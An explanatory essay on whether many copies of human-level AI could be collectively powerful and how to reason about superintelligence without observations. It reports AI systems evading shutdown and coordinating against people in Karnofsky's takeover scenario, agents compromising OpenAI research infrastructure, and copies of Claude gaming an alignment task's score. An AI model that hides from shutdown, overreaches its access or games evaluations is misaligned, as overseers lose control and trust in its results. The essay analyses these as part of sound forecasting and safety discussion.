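Suppose AI levels off and no system ever becomes more able than a typical person. As Noah Smith points out, companies could still build more systems. A city of a million people can do things that none of its residents could do alone, so a large number of ordinary AI systems might be very powerful together even if each one was not.

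### What software can do that employees can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over people because it is software. All of them grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What it means for a workforce |
|---|---|
| Fast input and output | A worker can take in several books in seconds |
| Adjustable thinking speed | More computing power lets a worker think faster or try several approaches at once |
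| Large memory | A worker can keep far more material in mind than a person can |
| Freedom to change computers | A worker can move to a better machine, perhaps in the middle of a task |
| Exact copying | A company can copy a worker's skills and memories, and start, pause or stop copies whenever it likes |
| Shared learning | What one copy learns can quickly reach all the others |

An AI with a vast memory would no longer be ordinary, so it is fairer to assume only that the AI can be copied, works fast and needs no rest. Even these advantages would greatly reduce the time needed to train workers. Ten years of full-time study take a person about 20,000 hours. An AI that learned ten times as fast and never stopped would finish in 83 days, and its owner could then copy it a thousand times. An AI of ordinary ability could therefore have the skills of a trained accountant or engineer.

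Sharing experience among copies of an AI is harder than copying a trained AI. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching somebody else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. A copy that studies the record of a negotiation can see that another copy accepted an offer, but not what would have happened if the other copy had refused.

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Many copies of an AI of ordinary human ability could amount to a speed or collective superintelligence, but not a quality one, since by assumption each copy is no cleverer than a person. Bostrom thinks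 any of the three could eventually build the other two, because a large enough workforce could do the research needed to design a cleverer machine.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity if they tried. He leaves aside whether they would want to.

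Karnofsky starts with one AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes far more computing power than running it. On his figures, training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the same computing power could provide

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

Whoever trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions and give them an economy at least as big as the human one.

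His figures for growth depend on what the copies can earn. He supposes that they might have the skills of scientists and financial traders. This is a generous reading of ordinary human ability, though training might give the copies some of those skills. A larger problem is that the copies would compete with one another. According to its developer, one forecasting AI took most of the easy profits on the prediction market Kalshi, so millions more like it would have found little left to earn.

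The rest of Karnofsky's argument assumes that AIs across the world would coordinate against people, including the AIs that people were relying on for help. He expects them to avoid being switched off by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, or by faking normal work on a company's own machines. So far, people have managed to switch AI off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But those agents were on OpenAI's computers and somebody had noticed them, whereas Karnofsky imagines copies that stay hidden until they are secure.

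If different companies' AIs stayed loyal to their owners, they would not unite against humanity, and Karnofsky's conclusion would not follow. But a company with 300 million obedient AI workers would still be much more powerful than any company today, and the people who controlled it would have most of that power.

### A workforce of a million copies

Now take a much smaller workforce of a million copies, each ten times as fast as a person. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. In full-time human workers, the copies provide

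1,000,000 × 10 × 8,760 / 2,000 = 43.8 million

Some forecasts are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. By the same arithmetic, those copies would do the work of 219 million people, although in the scenario they are also superintelligent.

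Forty-four million workers don't make discoveries 44 million times as fast as one. Ord describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which

growth in knowledge = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is existing knowledge, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge grows. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects what economists call stepping on toes. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress.

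If λ is 0.5, a million researchers count as only a thousand. But the same effect applies to the people they compete with. The table compares a million copies, before counting their extra speed and hours, with a field of 10,000 human researchers. The values of λ are illustrative.

| λ | A million copies count as | 10,000 people count as | Copies' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 times |
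| 0.75 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 times |

In this model, an increase in speed helps more than an equal increase in the number of workers. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate her own work, so the discount for duplicated work shouldn't apply to the 43.8-fold gain from speed and longer hours. With λ at 0.5, that gain raises the copies' advantage from 10 times to 438 times. Treating them as 43.8 million separate workers at human speed would give an advantage of only 66 times. Both figures apply only to thinking, since experiments would still take as long as before.

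λ might be higher for copies than for people. Human researchers often duplicate work because they don't know what their rivals are doing, whereas copies could tell one another everything. But λ might instead be lower, because copies of the same system may be more likely to have the same idea.

### How 64 copies rewrote Bun

Bun is a program that developers use to build, test and run JavaScript software. It contained 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and mistakes in managing memory often caused it to leak memory or crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes having Claude translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once while he supervised them. After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform. Sumner, who now works for Anthropic, thinks three engineers who knew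 the code well would have needed about a year.

The project therefore went about 33 times as fast as it would have with the engineers. There were up to 21 times as many workers, and each could work 4.4 times as many hours. Together these would explain a speed-up of up to 93 times, which is more than the whole gain. The copies worked up to 16,900 hours in total, compared with about 6,000 for the engineers, so if all 64 were always running, each achieved only about a third as much per hour as an engineer. They probably weren't all running the whole time, and if fewer than 23 were running on average, each copy achieved more per hour than an engineer.

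At their peak, the copies together wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, or 20 each, which is faster than any engineer could sustain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* reports that the translation itself took about two days. But none of the code worked at that point. The copies then had to fix about 16,000 errors before the program would compile, and they spent most of the remaining time getting it to pass its tests.

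The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. At $150 an hour, the engineers would have cost $900,000.

Few large projects suit a team of copies as well as this one. The old program already determined what the new one should do, its 1,448 files were easy to divide among the copies, and the tests contained more than a million automatic checks. A team designing a new product would have to decide what to build, and the members' decisions would affect one another.

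### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Nine copies of one doctor might all miss the same disease, so a vote among them would help much less than a vote among nine independent doctors. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of workers = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the actual number of workers and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. If ρ is 0.1, nine workers count as five independent ones, and a million count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, a million count as two.

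Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a model answer exam questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced no more variety than one. On mathematical word problems, they had the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers after debating, compared with about six when each only rechecked its own work. Most of the models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to the best ones.

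More capable models seem to have this problem too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of several models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out what their teammates know. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the cases and the model's accuracy would predict. Two weaker models showed no such excess. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes overall, but another copy may miss a larger share of them.

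Using different models might help. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends it, because a model that lacks knowledge of a chemical reaction will usually miss that gap when it criticises its own work. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing three families of models raised the effective size of a team. But *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no noticeable benefit from mixing models in tasks such as writing secure code, judging job applicants and reviewing research. Models with different names may still be similar, because companies train them on much of the same text.

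Copies can still catch many of one another's mistakes. In the Bun project, two copies reviewed every change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They found serious bugs in code that looked plausible and compiled. Even so, 19 known faults got through, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

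Shared blind spots do the most harm when all the copies are working on the same question or facing the same opponent. Someone who found a weakness like KataGo's could use it against a million copies. Shared blind spots matter less when the copies are doing separate jobs, such as answering different customers' letters, because the answer to one letter doesn't have to be independent of the answer to the next.

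### The cost of coordination

Eight workers can form 28 pairs, 64 can form 2,016, and a million can form about 500 billion. If every worker has to talk to every other, a large team will spend nearly all its time talking. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text its teams processed grew with the square of their size. Performance often rose at first and then fell as teams grew. On logical reasoning, one model's accuracy dropped by 27% when the team went from one copy to eight.

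The kind of task matters at least as much as the size of the team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning in a game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

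However, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing power, so each member of a team had less. Their results are about how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power. An owner who runs a million copies instead of one uses far more in total, and might gain even on tasks where dividing a fixed amount would do harm.

Copies sometimes do better when they don't talk to each other. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the results of an interacting team with the best of several separate attempts. On a problem about finding short routes, the team's routes were longer than the best separate attempt, by 5% with one model and 7% with another. Separate attempts work well here because a computer can easily measure which route is shortest.

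The copies rewriting Bun got in one another's way within about two minutes. They all shared one folder, where they ran commands that set aside unfinished changes, brought changes back, or threw work away. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four separate folders. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams grow more successfully when a fixed structure limits who communicates with whom.

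Human organisations coordinate their work through layers of managers, who pass on only part of what they know. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, so AI organisations might need fewer layers. But they consider it an open question how much a group of identical models gains from working together, beyond doing more things at once.

### Problems that need a better idea

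Adding more copies makes some problems easier to solve, but not others. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a certain idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million copies will think of it. But if the idea is beyond every copy, no number of copies will find it.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, compares research to picking apples to explain why a company can't double its gains by running a good agent twice. If the agent can reach only the low apples, the first run takes most of them and the second finds few left. People may pick more slowly but can reach higher, so agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones.

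METR compared AI agents with people on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and found that people became better value once the budget passed a threshold between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. The two oldest models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. METR expects agents will eventually keep up with people at any budget. The test did not measure how much agents would achieve with people helping them.

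Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, and shared their findings in a forum. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the copies beat human researchers, but the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried their method on a model it uses in production. Some copies had also found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. A larger team would have explored more ideas but also had more chances to find such tricks.

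### How many copies could a company run?

Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies depends on each copy taking little computing power to run. Today's models often do better when they reason at length, which takes more computing power. If the first AI of human ability needed 100 times as much per copy as he assumes, the same computers could run only three million copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's computers could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day when GPT-5 was its main model. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that measure OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7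 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

The million fast copies in the example would need about six times as much computing power as this estimate allows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year, and at that rate a company could make up the difference in about ten months. It might instead use the extra power for training or larger models, which would leave it with fewer copies, though perhaps better ones.

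Companies were using far fewer agents than that. In August 2026 OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, a figure that measures running time, not output. OpenAI also reports that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a million copies needed as much supervision as those that rewrote Bun, with one engineer for every 64, their owner would need about 16,000 engineers.

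## What is it reasonable to believe beforehand about a system nobody has observed?

Nobody has run a million copies of a human-level AI or built a superintelligence, so any estimate of what either could do goes beyond what people have observed. But people can have plenty of evidence about something they have never observed. Before July 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, yet engineers had good reason to expect that a spacecraft could get there, because they had tested its engines and could calculate how gravity would bend its path. There is indirect evidence about superintelligence too, although some critics conclude there is none. It is much weaker than the evidence about the Moon landing, because nobody knows any laws of intelligence as reliable as the law of gravity.

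People on both sides sometimes argue from ignorance, treating a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. A sceptic may reason that AI can't far exceed people because nobody has shown that it can, while a believer may reason that there is no limit at the human level because nobody has found one. Failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a tumour, and a scan detects 95% of tumours and never gives a false alarm. A clear scan lowers the chance to about 0.6%, but without a scan it stays at 10%.

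By this standard, we can learn little from the fact that nobody built a superintelligence in earlier decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. At that rate, developers in 2016 had about a ten-billionth of what they had in 2026, so they would probably have failed even if superintelligence is possible. The believer's search for a limit at the human level has been patchy too. Such a limit would have shown up in chess and Go, where programs went well past the best people, but nobody has looked for one yet in running a company.

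### Who has to prove what?

A burden of proof determines which side loses when neither can prove its case. Criminal courts need one because they have to reach a verdict, so they acquit when the prosecution doesn't prove guilt.

In a 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. But Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of that below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson argued that it was up to Yudkowsky to make the case, because Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few other people had adopted or tried out on other events.

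That is a good reason to ask Yudkowsky for an argument, but the lack of one doesn't make Hanson's figure correct. Unlike a court, a person forming a belief doesn't have to choose between two verdicts. Someone who gives a 30% chance that AI will level off near the human level is also giving a 70% chance that it won't, and needs reasons for both numbers. More detailed claims need more evidence, because more of their parts can be wrong. Yudkowsky's claim was detailed, since it specified one AI and a sudden change. But the claim that AI will level off near the human level is also more detailed than the claim that it will level off somewhere.

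Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government must also be able to justify a policy to the people it burdens. If it restricts the free release of AI models, for example, it owes an explanation to the companies that would have used them.

How much evidence a policy needs depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. If a flood has a 5% chance of doing £500 million of damage, the expected damage is £25 million. That justifies a £10 million wall that would prevent the flood, but not a £100 million one, even though the belief about the flood is the same in both cases. People can also choose who has to produce the evidence. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would require it from whoever wanted to build the more capable AI.

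### Spreading belief evenly

Someone with no evidence might try to be neutral by giving every possibility the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works well for dice, because a die has six similar faces and there is only one sensible way to list the outcomes.

The principle of indifference gives each possible outcome an equal chance, so its results depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the options are that AI will or won't far exceed people, each has a 50% chance. If the options are that AI will stop below people, stop near them or far exceed them, the chance that it far exceeds them falls to 33%, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

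Putting numbers on ability doesn't remove the problem, because the answer still depends on which scale we spread our belief over. Suppose the greatest possible ability is 1,000 times a typical person's, and the best AI anybody ever builds will fall somewhere between 1 and 1,000 times. If we spread belief evenly over the levels, the chance that it exceeds 10 times is 99%, because nearly all the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are above 10. If we spread it evenly over the logarithm of the level, the chance is 67%, because 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each get a third of the probability.

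| Range of possible levels (typical person = 1) | Chance of exceeding 10, spread evenly over levels | Chance of exceeding 10, spread evenly over logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 9–10% | 4% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 99% | 67% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 99% | 33% |

Statisticians often prefer to work with the logarithm of a quantity whose size they don't know, partly because the result doesn't depend on the units. But they still have to choose where the range begins and ends, and in the table that choice moves the answer from 4% to 83%. The limit on ability is one of the main things in dispute, so whoever picks the range has already assumed much of the answer. And since researchers have no agreed scale of intelligence, "ten times human ability" has no fixed meaning.

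### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used indifference in a cleverer way, by combining it with a record of what has already happened. He imagined a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, and treated every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. It follows that

chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

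A sceptic could note that researchers have worked on AI for about seventy years without building a superintelligence, and put the chance of one in the next year at 1/72, or about 1.4%. A believer could instead count the fields where AI has reached expert level and then surpassed the experts. To use an invented count, if AI had reached expert level in ten fields and surpassed the experts in all ten, the chance of it surpassing them in the next field where it reaches expert level would be 11/12, or 92%.

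Both counts could be accurate, and we can't use the rule to decide which is more relevant. After seventy failures, the rule gives a 58% chance of success within the next century and 93% within the next thousand years, so the sceptic can use it to argue that success won't come soon, but not that it will never come. After ten successes, the chance that AI would also surpass the experts in all of the next hundred fields is only about 10%, and superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all fields. The believer's count also leaves out any field where AI hasn't yet reached expert level.

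In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting, explains a more basic fault in the rule. Before the first trial, it gives a 50% chance of success. In 1950, just after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within a year. In 2003, it would have given the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. Using months instead of years as trials makes this worse, since the rule then gives a 50% chance in the first month and 92% in the first year.

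Davidson's solution is, in effect, to replace the 2 in the formula with a larger number that gives a sensible chance for the first year. If we start with a 1 in 300 chance of building a superintelligence in the first year, then after seventy years of failure the chance for the next year would be 1 in 370, or about 0.3%. Davidson would choose the starting figure from similar past cases or, failing that, common sense. The forecaster must also decide when the trials began and what counts as a trial. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published his longer report on this method.

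The answer Laplace's rule gives depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, but a year of research with 2026 computers is hardly comparable to a year with 1956 ones. We could count units of computing power instead. If its use grows tenfold a year, next year's developers will use about nine times as much as everyone before them combined, and the rule gives them a 90% chance of success, compared with 1.4% when we count years. The 90% figure is hard to believe, because the rule would also have given about 90% in each earlier year of such growth, and would have been wrong every time.

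### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Davidson's remedy depends on finding similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. The "outside view" is an estimate based on a reference class, and the "inside view" is one based on the details of the case itself.

The outside view has a good record on everyday plans. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, on average. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had asked themselves when they finished the previous year.

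Hanson's reference class for AI was the few times growth had suddenly become much faster. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The number of human hunters then doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He inferred that another transition might be due within a century, and that the economy would then double every week to a month. He was predicting the growth of the whole economy, not how clever any single machine would become.

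Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI for an outside view, meaning a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. In 2008 he proposed thinking about causes instead. Computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers had designed them. He argued that if minds a million times faster took over the design work, progress should speed up, whatever the old trend had been. He declined to say by how much, because he thought this kind of reasoning could support only loose conclusions about the direction of change.

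Hanson answered that he and Yudkowsky were both choosing which features of the world to pay attention to. A hammer resembles a mask if you want to decorate a wall, because then texture and colour matter. If you want to drive in nails, weight and length matter, and the mask is irrelevant. Hanson preferred features that economists had used for decades to explain growth. Yudkowsky replied that a person needs some idea of causes even to know which features matter. We can predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people have, or because we know that a chemical in it stops nerves from controlling muscles. Knowing how the chemical works would also let us predict its effect on a kind of creature that nobody had ever poisoned.

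Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. If rapid self-improvement were easy, Engelbart's team should have had a huge advantage. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky thought that a mouse had almost nothing in common with an AI that redesigns itself. But he admitted that he struggled to think of a historical case in which loose causal reasoning and an extrapolated trend had disagreed, so he couldn't show that causal reasoning, his own method, is usually more accurate. Hanson thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that his own series would not continue roughly as before.

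Yudkowsky is right that a trend can change when its causes change, but a causal argument can go wrong by leaving out a cause. If thought became a million times faster, progress might speed up far less, because it also depends on things like experiments and factories. His conclusion that progress would speed up could still be true, since he didn't say by how much. But judging how powerful AI would be requires at least a rough estimate of the size of the speedup, and his method doesn't provide one.

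### Six reference classes for the effects of superhuman AI

Forecasts about superintelligence vary greatly with the comparison chosen. Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with a different one. One LessWrong contributor compared beliefs about superintelligence with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson compared superintelligence with farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a comparison, it would be the origin of life, after which nothing went on as before.

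In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collects many comparisons and looks at how widely they vary. He assumes that superhuman AI exists and asks how likely it is to cause human extinction and what share of human resources it would come to control. The table gives his estimates for effects over fifty years, or the nearest equivalent.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Lowest and highest estimates |
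|---|---|---|
| New species with greater intelligence or new abilities | Share of other species' resources that they take | Almost 0 to 50% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources that they control | 5% to 50% |
| AI systems so far | Future share of the economy, if trends continue | 34% to 69% |
| Major inventions | Chance that an invention transforms society | 1% to 18% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% |
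| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 59% |

Depending on how he combines the classes, his estimates range from 5% to 60% for the share of resources under AI control, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance of human extinction by 2070.

Much of the variation comes from deciding what belongs in a class. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after people reached them. If humans are the only relevant intelligent species, the estimate is that a new intelligent species would wipe out 50% of large animal species. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions. The average over all eight is about 6%, and the average over 450 primate species is 0.1%. The estimate changes by a factor of 450 depending on the class, even though the facts about extinctions stay the same.

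Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise still has some use. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the list shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The most alarming figures, for instance, come from the fate of other animals after humans arrived. He also notes that the best forecasters usually start with a reference class and then adjust. That seems a fair defence of using the classes as a starting point. They bear on whether greater intelligence brings power, but they can't help us judge whether AI will become more intelligent than people, because he assumes at the outset that it will.

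### Is there any suitable class?

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can get a useful probability of human extinction from AI in this way. They accept that no reference class is perfect and that AI extinction differs from other risks in degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on the records it uses, but the estimate is still good enough to set a premium. They think extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that estimates of its probability mean almost nothing.

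They also reject two alternatives, estimating the risk from theory and trusting people's judgement. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids, which they have never seen hit the Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size with frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. People's judgements, meanwhile, differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

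A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that she can estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. On one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. So someone could predict elections very well and still greatly exaggerate the chance of rare disasters without anyone noticing.

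This argument is strong when applied to extinction but weaker when applied to whether AI will surpass people. AI has already passed the best people at chess and Go, and those games resemble the next field much more than any past event resembles human extinction. They are a biased sample of fields, but an analyst can at least describe the bias. The difficulty with rare events also matters less, because hardly anyone in this dispute puts the chance that AI will far exceed people at one in a million.

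The argument also counts against confident forecasts that little will happen. If nothing in history is similar enough to AI, then history has no good precedent for slow and manageable change either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, could answer that they rely on an explanation of why people adopt technology slowly, not on how often past inventions turned out to be harmless. That is reasonable, but they then have to defend their claims about causes in the same way Yudkowsky defends his.

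### "AI is different"

*But AI is Different* (2026), a guest post on the newsletter AI Policy Takes, objects to the way believers in superintelligence dismiss comparisons. For example, when a critic points out that people have controlled other people by force for thousands of years, a believer replies that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. When a critic observes that no company has fired its programmers to buy more computers, the believer replies that a cleverer system would get around whatever is holding progress back.

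The author calls this reasoning "self-sealing". Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so no fact about present systems can refute a claim about it, and believers can always imagine it clever enough to overcome the latest objection. If no observation could change the belief, that would explain why well-informed people with the same facts give risk estimates as far apart as 1% and 50%. The author adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair arguments about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

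A commenter who claims to be an AI agent replies that this last point applies to everyone. If we know too little to say that AI is different from earlier technologies, we also know too little to say that it is the same. The commenter thinks we should therefore be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution. Another commenter argues that some differences are clear. Electricity and television could not have done all of people's mental work, so their failure to do it is poor evidence that AI will fail.

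The objection is right about believers who say only that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way, since that reply could answer any objection, including a correct one. The objection doesn't apply to differences that people can check today. Anyone can confirm that a company can copy a trained AI but not a trained accountant, and then work out what the copies could and couldn't do. Sceptics can also protect their beliefs from evidence, for example by announcing a new bottleneck whenever AI gets past an old one. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided this by committing in advance to claims about forecasting and persuasion.

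### Is human ability just one point on a long scale?

One argument for expecting AI to surpass people is that human ability is just one point on a range of intelligence that runs from insects through mice to people and perhaps far beyond. It would be a strange coincidence if AI stopped at that point. This argument doesn't require a reference class of inventions or disasters. Carlsmith makes part of this case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because they depend on a brain whose energy, size and signalling speed are tightly constrained.

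Sceptics use the same idea. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect runaway progress to begin when AI reaches it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and argues that developers shouldn't use it as the natural standard for AI. If Walsh is right, AI could pass the human level without anything dramatic happening at that point and still end up far above it.

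The argument assumes that the scale continues well above us. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay that questions the usual conclusion, explains that people often support this assumption by pointing to the huge gap between humans and other animals. But that gap is evidence of how much room there is below us. A climber who has come up 3,000 metres can't tell from that whether the summit is 10 metres away or another 3,000. Evidence for room above us has to come from elsewhere, such as the physical limits on brains or the margin by which chess programs beat people.

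The argument also assumes that whatever stops AI from improving has nothing to do with people. If so, we can roughly estimate how likely it is to stop near the human level. Suppose that AI is equally likely to stop at any point on a logarithmic scale covering a millionfold range of ability, and that "near the human level" means within a factor of two either way. The chance of stopping there is then about 10%. This estimate uses the principle of indifference again, so it depends on the choice of scale, and a narrower range would make the coincidence less surprising. If AI stalled because its training data came from people, stopping near the human level wouldn't be a coincidence. The argument is therefore a good reason to ask what would make AI stop there, but it loses its force if somebody finds a cause.

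Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that AI probably won't stop *near* the human level. It might stop below it. AI already does many tasks at least as well as typical people, but not all of them.

### The first species able to build a civilisation

According to one evolutionary argument, humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom describes humans as probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we filled that role because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it.

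If a species builds a civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough to do so, the first species to ask how intelligent it is should be just above the minimum needed. It would be surprising if that minimum were also the most intelligence that physics allows.

The long period Deutsch describes, when people had modern brains but no cities, may not count much against the claim that civilisation came quickly, because evolution is slow. If our ancestors' brains grew fourfold from chimpanzee size at a steady rate over five million years, they would have grown by only about 9% in any 300,000 years. Our ancestors could therefore have reached the threshold for civilisation and stayed close to it for that long. This is only a rough check, because brain size is a crude measure of intelligence and the growth may have come in bursts.

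A more serious problem is that our ancestors may have been intelligent enough to build cities long before they did, but lacked a stable climate, a large enough population or crops worth planting. In that case, we can infer little about the minimum intelligence needed from the date of the first city. Neanderthals raise a similar problem. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) notes that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction, and so prevented two species with human-like intelligence from living on Earth together. If Neanderthals could have built a civilisation given more time, then the first species to build one was not the first that could have, and may have been some way above the minimum intelligence needed.

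The minimum may also apply to an ability other than individual problem-solving. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of short-term memory, but people are far better at learning from one another and passing on what they learn. If that ability made civilisation possible, then by the same argument, people may be only just good enough at sharing knowledge. The room for improvement beyond the human level would then be largely in how quickly and completely minds can learn from one another, and software has its clearest advantage there because it can copy itself.

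## How can evidence from today's systems count for or against far stronger ones?

People can study superintelligence before it exists by extrapolating from weaker systems, using theory to work out what no system could do, and naming in advance the results that would make one view more likely than another. Engineers do similar things before they build a bridge. They can test a small model, calculate the greatest load the steel could carry, and predict how far the deck should sag under a row of lorries.

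### Extrapolating from weaker systems

Extrapolation works best for a model's skill at predicting text. As developers use larger models, more data and more computing power, the logarithm of perplexity falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Genewein and colleagues say scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down.

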